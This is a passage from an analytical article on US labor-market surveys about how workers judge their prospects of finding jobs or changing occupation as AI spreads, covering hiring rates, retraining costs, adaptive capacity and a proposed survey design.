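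He and Kircher also found that job seekers' expectations tend to be too low when the economy is expanding. This finding fits the pessimism of employed workers in the 2020s better than the optimism that Mueller and co-authors found. Over-optimism among the long-term unemployed is weak evidence about the New York Fed's headline figure, which comes from employed people imagining a job search. If they lost their jobs, some would find work sooner than they expected, and others might stay hopeful too long and turn down offers they should accept.

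### Why hiring has been weak

Finding work can be hard even when few people are unemployed. If s is the share of workers who become unemployed each month and f is the share of unemployed people who find a job, the unemployment rate settles at about

u = s / (s + f).

With the separation rate s at 1.1%, a job-finding rate of 30% leads to unemployment of 3.5%. A job-finding rate of 25% leads to 4.2%, close to the actual rate of 4.1% in the summer of 2026. Unemployment stays low because few people lose their jobs, but those who do need longer to find another. Brown and Rothschild report that by October, new claims for unemployment benefits had been below 200,000 for a month, which has rarely happened since the 1960s.

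This "low-hire, low-fire" market had started to change by late 2026, though not decisively. In November, Irwin and Brown wrote in *Low unemployment, but job worries persist* (2026) that hiring was picking up but finding work could still be a long struggle. At the end of that month, economists were still waiting to see whether the improvement would last (Marketplace, *Economists are looking for signs of changes*, 2026). There were also concerns that higher interest rates, meant to reduce inflation, would hurt the labor market.

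The San Francisco Fed separated changes in how easily each group found jobs from the effect of changes in the age, sex and education of the unemployed. The pattern it found was unusual for this stage of an expansion. Among unemployed people, finding work became harder for groups that normally find it more easily. The Fed suggests several possible causes, including cuts at technology companies, fewer managers, less work for government contractors and AI starting to displace workers in professional occupations. Among people who had not been looking for work, finding a job became harder for groups that usually struggle to find one, perhaps because the exceptional demand for labor after the pandemic had ended.

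AI fits the first of these patterns better than the second, since professional work is more exposed to it. But cuts to technology companies and contractors would hurt many of the same people. Job-finding weakened among unemployed people with traditionally good prospects, while confidence dropped most among workers with less education and lower incomes. AI may therefore have made it harder for some professionals to find work without being the main reason less-educated workers expect to struggle.

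The Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, estimated in November 2026 that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. Such estimates depend heavily on the assumed trend. If there were 50 million such jobs at the start, assuming growth that was 0.4 percentage points a year slower would shrink the gap by about 1.4 million jobs over seven years. Even a reliable estimate couldn't show how much of the gap was due to AI rather than other causes, such as companies hiring too many office workers just after the pandemic and then stopping.

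Research on employers also gives mixed results. In October 2026, Liberty Street Economics noted that total pay and headcount had changed little as AI spread, while narrower studies found less hiring of people early in their careers or in occupations exposed to AI. Its analysis of a 2025 survey found that small businesses using AI were more likely than others to expect to add workers over the next year, even after adjusting for differences between the firms and their owners. AI did not necessarily cause these plans, since growing companies may be quicker to try new technology, but the plans don't suggest that small businesses were adopting AI mainly to cut jobs.

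If worry about AI makes workers less confident of finding another job, it could also reduce hiring, even where AI has replaced no one. Workers who doubt that they could find another job are less likely to leave the one they have, and when fewer people leave, employers have fewer positions to refill. *Rising Labor Market Anxiety and Declining Quits* (Lee, 2026) examines the first part of this process, how workers' anxiety affects quitting and moves between employers.

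The New York Fed's survey only partly supports this idea. In February 2026, workers put their chance of leaving their job voluntarily within a year at 15.9%, a record low, and their expectation of finding a job was also near its low. By May the expected quit rate had risen to 20.8%, the highest in years, although confidence in finding a job had slipped further. Quartz found this combination in every age, education and income group. Some of these workers may have planned to leave only once they had another offer, which is much safer than losing a job today and then starting a search.

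## How easy Americans think it would be to change occupation

Few surveys measure how easy Americans think it would be to change occupation. The most useful national figures are from 2017, when Gallup and Northeastern University asked workers to imagine losing their job to new technology. About half (51%) thought they would need more education or training to get an equivalent job, and 43% were confident they could obtain it.

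The New York Fed's job-finding question doesn't show how easy people think it would be to change occupation, because it covers any kind of job. Suppose an insurance company lays off a claims clerk because it is losing customers. Other insurers still need clerks, so her experience helps her. If the company lays her off because AI can process claims, other insurers are probably cutting the same jobs, and she has to compete with the clerks they dismiss. She may need to train for other work, start again at a junior level or accept lower pay. A clerk who has always found work quickly could therefore have good reason to feel confident about an ordinary layoff, but not about one caused by AI.

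### The closest questions

In November 2023, researchers at Rutgers University asked 677 employed Americans how confident they were of finding "another job as good or better" if they lost or wanted to leave their current one. The Heldrich Center's *U.S. Workers Assess the Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Jobs* (2024) includes the question but not the answers, which were left for a later release. The answers would not show whether people were thinking of a new employer or a new occupation.

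The same survey found that 30% of employed people were concerned that employers' use of AI would eliminate their "job/occupation". The share was 36% among people without a four-year degree and 20% among those with one. The question combines losing a job with losing an occupation, which are very different events. A bookkeeper can lose her job when her firm buys new software, but her occupation still exists as long as other firms hire bookkeepers.

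*AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) asked online freelancers in Kenya more directly about their own ability to move because of AI. It found that 79% were confident they could move to new job opportunities if AI tools replaced some aspects of their current work. But a transcriber who lost half her work to AI could take "new job opportunities" to mean correcting AI transcripts, which is hardly a new occupation. Freelancers also look for new clients all the time, so their confidence is a poor guide to how American employees feel.

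Gallup surveyed 2,871 American workers in 2017, with a margin of error of ±3 points. Different groups were about equally likely to think they would need training but differed widely in how confident they were of getting it.

| Group | Would need training | Confident of getting it | Not confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 51% | 43% | 25% |
| Aged 18 to 35 | 47% | 52% | 17% |
| Aged 51 to 65 | 53% | 34% | 35% |
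| Bachelor's degree or higher | 47% | 53% | 15% |
| No bachelor's degree | 52% | 37% | 31% |
| White-collar | 52% | 51% | 16% |
| Blue-collar | 50% | 34% | 36% |

These percentages don't show how many workers would need training and also expect to get it. The 43% who were confident might all be among the 51% who said they would need training, or all among the 49% who didn't. A pollster could show the overlap by reporting confidence separately for workers who said they would need training.

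Respondents could also interpret "equivalent" differently. Some of the 27% who thought they would not need training may have imagined doing the same work for another employer. A cashier whose shop installs self-checkout machines can do that only while other shops still hire cashiers.

### Thinking about a move

In a May 2026 poll that SurveyMonkey ran with CNBC, 9% of workers said they had changed their industry because of AI, and another 15% said they were considering it (SurveyMonkey, 2026). The shares were almost the same in SurveyMonkey's next quarterly poll, at 10% and 13% (SurveyMonkey, 2026). The later poll describes this as a change of "target industry", which people can make by applying for jobs in a new industry, so the 10% may include many who haven't moved.

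Workers can change industry without changing occupation, as when an accountant leaves a bank for a hospital. They can also change occupation within the same industry, as when a bank teller becomes a loan officer at the same bank.

Many of these workers don't seem to be trying to avoid AI. In the later poll, 23% of those who had changed or considered changing industries chose technology, media and telecommunications, slightly more than the 22% who chose healthcare, education and social assistance. In May, technology workers had been especially likely to say that AI made their jobs less secure. Some newcomers may expect AI to create work in technology, or may want the pay.

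SurveyMonkey also reports that one in five workers are considering a trade or manual job because of AI. Of all workers, 13% only think about it sometimes, 4% are actively considering or planning a switch, and 3% say they are in the middle of one.

*AI Is Getting Real, But the Real Work Is Still Ahead* (2026), by the workforce nonprofit Jobs for the Future (JFF), reports on a November 2025 survey of more than 3,000 people that asked about careers instead of industries. It found that 55% did not believe they needed to change career paths because of AI, 12% were considering a change in the near future, 8% were considering one in the longer term and 14% were unsure. JFF describes the remaining 11% in one place as actively changing career paths and in another as having already changed their plans, which is much easier to do.

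JFF deliberately surveyed extra people of color, women, people without degrees and people with criminal records. Among people of color, 38% were changing careers or planning to soon, compared with 23% overall, so the overall figure is too high unless JFF weighted these groups to their share of the population.

Age made an even larger difference. JFF found that 44% of people aged 16 to 34 had considered changing careers because of AI, compared with 4% of workers aged 55 and over. Older workers may think a change would be too hard, or may expect to retire before they need one, and the question doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

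The share is higher in a survey that didn't limit the reason to AI. Newswav (2026) reports that 43% of more than 4,000 workers surveyed by FlexJobs in February were "actively" looking to switch career fields this year. FlexJobs runs a job-search site, and if it recruited respondents there, they would be more likely than most workers to be looking. Keith Spencer, a FlexJobs career expert, said many people who want to leave their job haven't worked out how their skills would apply in a new field. A survey that only counts people who want to switch doesn't measure that obstacle.

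In a HarrisX and Merit America poll of 3,048 low-paid workers, 56% thought they might have to change jobs because of AI, and 49% thought they could lose their jobs, Axios reports. So at least 7% thought they might have to change jobs but not that they could lose theirs, perhaps because they expected their pay or duties to get worse. "Change jobs" can also mean doing the same work elsewhere.

Workers may consider leaving their occupation because another looks easy to enter, or because their own seems to have no future. Many others have had little reason to consider it. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that only 5% of American workers thought AI would be capable of 80% or more of their present job by 2030. If more workers come to expect this, some of the 55% who told JFF they had no need to change careers will consider changing for the first time.

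### Wanting training and expecting to get it

In the HarrisX poll, 86% of the low-paid workers said they would take part in free training, and 76% said it would make them feel more confident and prepared for AI. The offer covered the cost of the course but didn't specify how long it would take or who would pay participants' rent in the meantime. Saying yes also didn't commit them to enrolling.

People seem less keen when the training isn't free. JFF found that 37% of respondents wanted to become more familiar with AI tools, down from 48% a year earlier. The main obstacles they reported were a lack of time (37%), the price of courses and tools (33%) and trouble finding reliable information (30%). These obstacles should be much more serious for someone changing occupation, since learning to use a chatbot takes far less time and money than qualifying as an electrician.

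Robert Half, a staffing company, asked more than 2,500 workers what they would do if their jobs became automated and they were asked to change roles. Half said they would train to stay, 16% would look for a job at another company, 12% would look for another job at the same company and 21% were unsure. In this scenario the employer already has another role to offer, and some workers who would train for a guaranteed job might not do so if they had only a chance of getting one.

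In the 2017 Gallup survey, 49% said they would look to an employer for training if technology took their job. Among blue-collar workers, the figure was 59%. Another 21% of all respondents preferred traditional college or university programs, and 16% preferred online ones. An employer has little reason to train someone it has let go, so many of these workers would first have to persuade a new employer to hire them without the skills. Getting hired that way may be realistic for a warehouse job but not for nursing.

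PYMNTS's *Retraining Emerges as Leading Response to AI Job Disruption* describes a later Northeastern survey of 6,000 people in the United States and Canada. After reading scenarios about AI and offshoring, respondents chose retraining as the most effective response, ahead of regulating AI or expanding social programs. They preferred retraining whether they expected AI to replace human work or support it. The survey doesn't show whether workers have become more confident since 2017, because it asked about policy, and a 60-year-old who believes that the government should pay for retraining may still doubt that it would get her a job.

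The University of Phoenix's 2026 Career Optimism Index found more optimism. Half of workers said AI made them more confident about "pivoting to a new role", The American Bazaar (2026) reports. The university sells education to working adults, who are more likely to enroll if they think a new role is within reach. The question also measures a change in confidence rather than its level, so the half could include workers who still doubt they could change roles and leave out those who were always sure they could. A "new role" could also mean a promotion rather than a new occupation.

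In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), 50% of workers were extremely or very confident that they could adapt their skills for their current job, but only 40% were as confident that they would control their career path. Only 11% were highly confident that government agencies would be helpful if AI significantly affected their jobs, while 58% had little or no confidence.

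| Survey | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SurveyMonkey, May 2026 | 24% changed or considered changing industry because of AI | Whether their occupation would change |
| JFF, November 2025 | 23% changing or planning to change career paths soon because of AI | Whether they expect to succeed |
| Axios, October to November 2025 | 86% of low-paid workers would take free training | Living costs during training |
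| Gallup, autumn 2017 | 43% confident of getting the training they would need | Whether it would lead to a job |
| The American Bazaar, 2026 | 50% more confident about a new role because of AI | How confident they are |

### From training to a job

To change occupation through training, a worker has to get a place she can afford, finish the course and find an employer who will hire her. Her chance of succeeding is

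P(new occupation) = P(place) × P(finishing, given a place) × P(hired, given finishing).

Suppose she puts each of these three chances at 80%. She would sound confident if a pollster asked about them one at a time, but her chance of reaching the new occupation would be only 51% (0.8³). If she put the chance of being hired at 30% and the other two at 80%, her chance of changing occupation would be 19%. One survey could then correctly find her confident about training while another correctly found her pessimistic about changing occupation.

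The chance of being hired also depends on how many other people want the same jobs. If 100 laid-off clerks train as dental assistants in a town with 40 openings, at most 40 of them can get those jobs, even if each clerk believes her chance is 80%. Someone who changes occupation for personal reasons rarely faces a sudden rush of competitors, but this could be common if AI reduced demand for one kind of work everywhere at once. Workers who judge their chances by a friend's successful career change may be too optimistic.

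### Who has the means to move

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, measured workers' ability to cope with losing their jobs, rather than their beliefs about that ability. They scored 356 occupations, which cover 95.9% of the American workforce, on "adaptive capacity". Fintech News lists the score's components as net liquid wealth, skill transferability, geographic density and age.

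Workers with savings can pay for training and wait for a good offer. Those with transferable skills have less to learn, and those in densely populated areas have more employers within reach. Younger workers have more years to earn back the cost of changing occupation.

The workers most exposed to AI tend to have more of these advantages. Of the 37.1 million in the top quarter of exposure, 26.5 million (71%) are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. If exposure and capacity were unrelated, the share would be about half. (Fintech News gives it as 40%, which doesn't match the two totals.)

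Another 6.1 million workers, or 4.2% of the workforce in the study, are in occupations with high exposure and low capacity, mainly clerical and administrative jobs. The remaining 4.5 million highly exposed workers fall between these groups.

Gallup's results broadly fit this pattern. White-collar workers, whose jobs are generally more exposed to language models, were more confident of getting training than blue-collar workers. Confidence also fell with age, as the index would predict. But clerical workers are usually counted as white-collar, and the average could hide low confidence among them. If they made up a fifth of white-collar workers and only 30% of them were confident, the average would still reach Gallup's 51% with 56% of the others confident. A survey meant to find the people at greatest risk should therefore report clerical workers separately.

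The index describes occupations, so it can mislead about individuals. Lawyers as a group are well placed to change occupation, but a 61-year-old lawyer with large debts in a small town may find it hard, while a young secretary with savings may find it easy. Skills that transfer well today may also lose value if AI reduces demand in several related occupations. For example, an editor could easily move into marketing, but employers may need fewer people in marketing too.

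Manning and Aguirre stress that exposure means workers' tasks might change, not that they will lose their jobs. The 6.1 million are the workers who would probably struggle most if they lost their jobs, and the figure isn't a forecast of how many will.

### Pay after a change

Leaving an exposed occupation often means moving to one that pays less. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, compared projections of how exposed each occupation is to AI and found that those published since 2020 link higher exposure with higher salaries. The projections differ considerably, so the researchers averaged five, including their own, and found that jobs in healthcare practice offered the best combination of high pay and low exposure. This supports the choice of the many workers considering healthcare, although the best-paid jobs there require years of study and a license.

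Earlier automation also left some workers with worse choices than others. Steele and Cruz describe how computers took over routine clerical work and middle-income manufacturing jobs in the late twentieth century. Workers with less education ended up in low-paid service jobs, while highly educated workers found well-paid jobs elsewhere. Even workers who found a new occupation might earn much less than before.

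AI may make some occupations easier to enter but less well paid. According to research by Autor and Thompson that Steele and Cruz cite, automating an occupation's expert tasks opens it to more workers but lowers wages, while automating its simpler tasks raises wages but opens it to fewer workers. For example, satellite navigation means Uber drivers no longer need to know a city's streets by heart, so a worker could correctly say that driving has become easier to get into but a worse way to earn a living.

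Experiments give some reason to think AI could help newcomers. In a study of 5,000 call-center workers, access to AI-generated scripts raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14%, with larger gains among less skilled workers. In another experiment, with 453 marketers and grant writers, ChatGPT also helped less skilled writers more. But all of these people already worked in the occupations studied, so the results don't show that a former truck driver could get hired as a marketer. Employers may also need fewer marketers if each one works faster.

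PYMNTS describes research affiliated with the Harvard Kennedy School which found that retraining raised displaced workers' earnings on average, but by less when they moved into occupations highly exposed to AI. The gain can be smaller even though those occupations pay more overall, because their average salaries include experienced workers and a newcomer starts near the bottom. People who complete retraining may be more determined or better off than those who don't, so a fair test has to compare similar workers.

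Retraining can raise a worker's pay and still not be worth it for her. Suppose she can take a job at $40,000 now or spend nine months and $8,000 training for one at $50,000. Including the $30,000 in wages she gives up, training costs her $38,000. The new job pays $10,000 a year more, so she needs almost four years in it to break even, before taxes. A 30-year-old would have decades to benefit, but someone who planned to retire in four years would lose money. Older workers who see little point in changing occupation may therefore be right.

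### A better question

To measure how easy workers think a change would be, a pollster needs to say what they would change to, what it would pay, how long the training would take and what it would cost. Respondents could first choose the most suitable of several occupations outside their current field, each with a realistic training period. The main question might then read:

> Suppose employers stopped hiring people for your kind of work because of AI. You could train as a dental assistant. The course takes 12 months and costs you $5,000, and you would earn nothing during it. What is the chance, from 0 to 100%, that two years from now you would be working as a dental assistant and earning at least 80% of your current pay?

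The pollster could randomly vary the cost of the course (nothing, $5,000 or $20,000) and the pay target (60%, 80% or 100% of current pay), which makes nine versions. With 2,700 workers, 900 would see each cost and 900 each pay target. If the answers had a standard deviation of 29 points, the margin of error for the difference between two costs would be about 2.7 points before weighting. A fall in the average from 40% when the course is free to 25% when it costs $20,000 would show that money is a serious obstacle. If the average hardly changed, pollsters would have to look for other obstacles, such as age or doubts about being hired.

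In a second question, researchers would ask the same workers how likely they would be, after an ordinary layoff, to find a job in their current occupation within the same two years and with the same pay target. The difference between the two answers would show how much harder they think it is to change occupation than to change employer. Respondents could also give separate chances of getting a place on a course, finishing it and being hired, to show which step worries them most.

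Asking some people about two pay targets would help catch careless answers. They should not rate the higher target as more likely than the lower one, because a job that pays at least 100% of current pay also pays at least 80%.

Nobody can directly check answers about an imagined situation, so the pollster should also ask respondents how likely they are to be in a different occupation in two years, with no conditions attached, and interview them again after the two years. At the rate Americans lose jobs, at most about 320 of the 2,700 respondents would become unemployed in the first year, and only some of those would change occupation. Testing the forecasts of displaced workers in particular would take a much larger sample or several more years.
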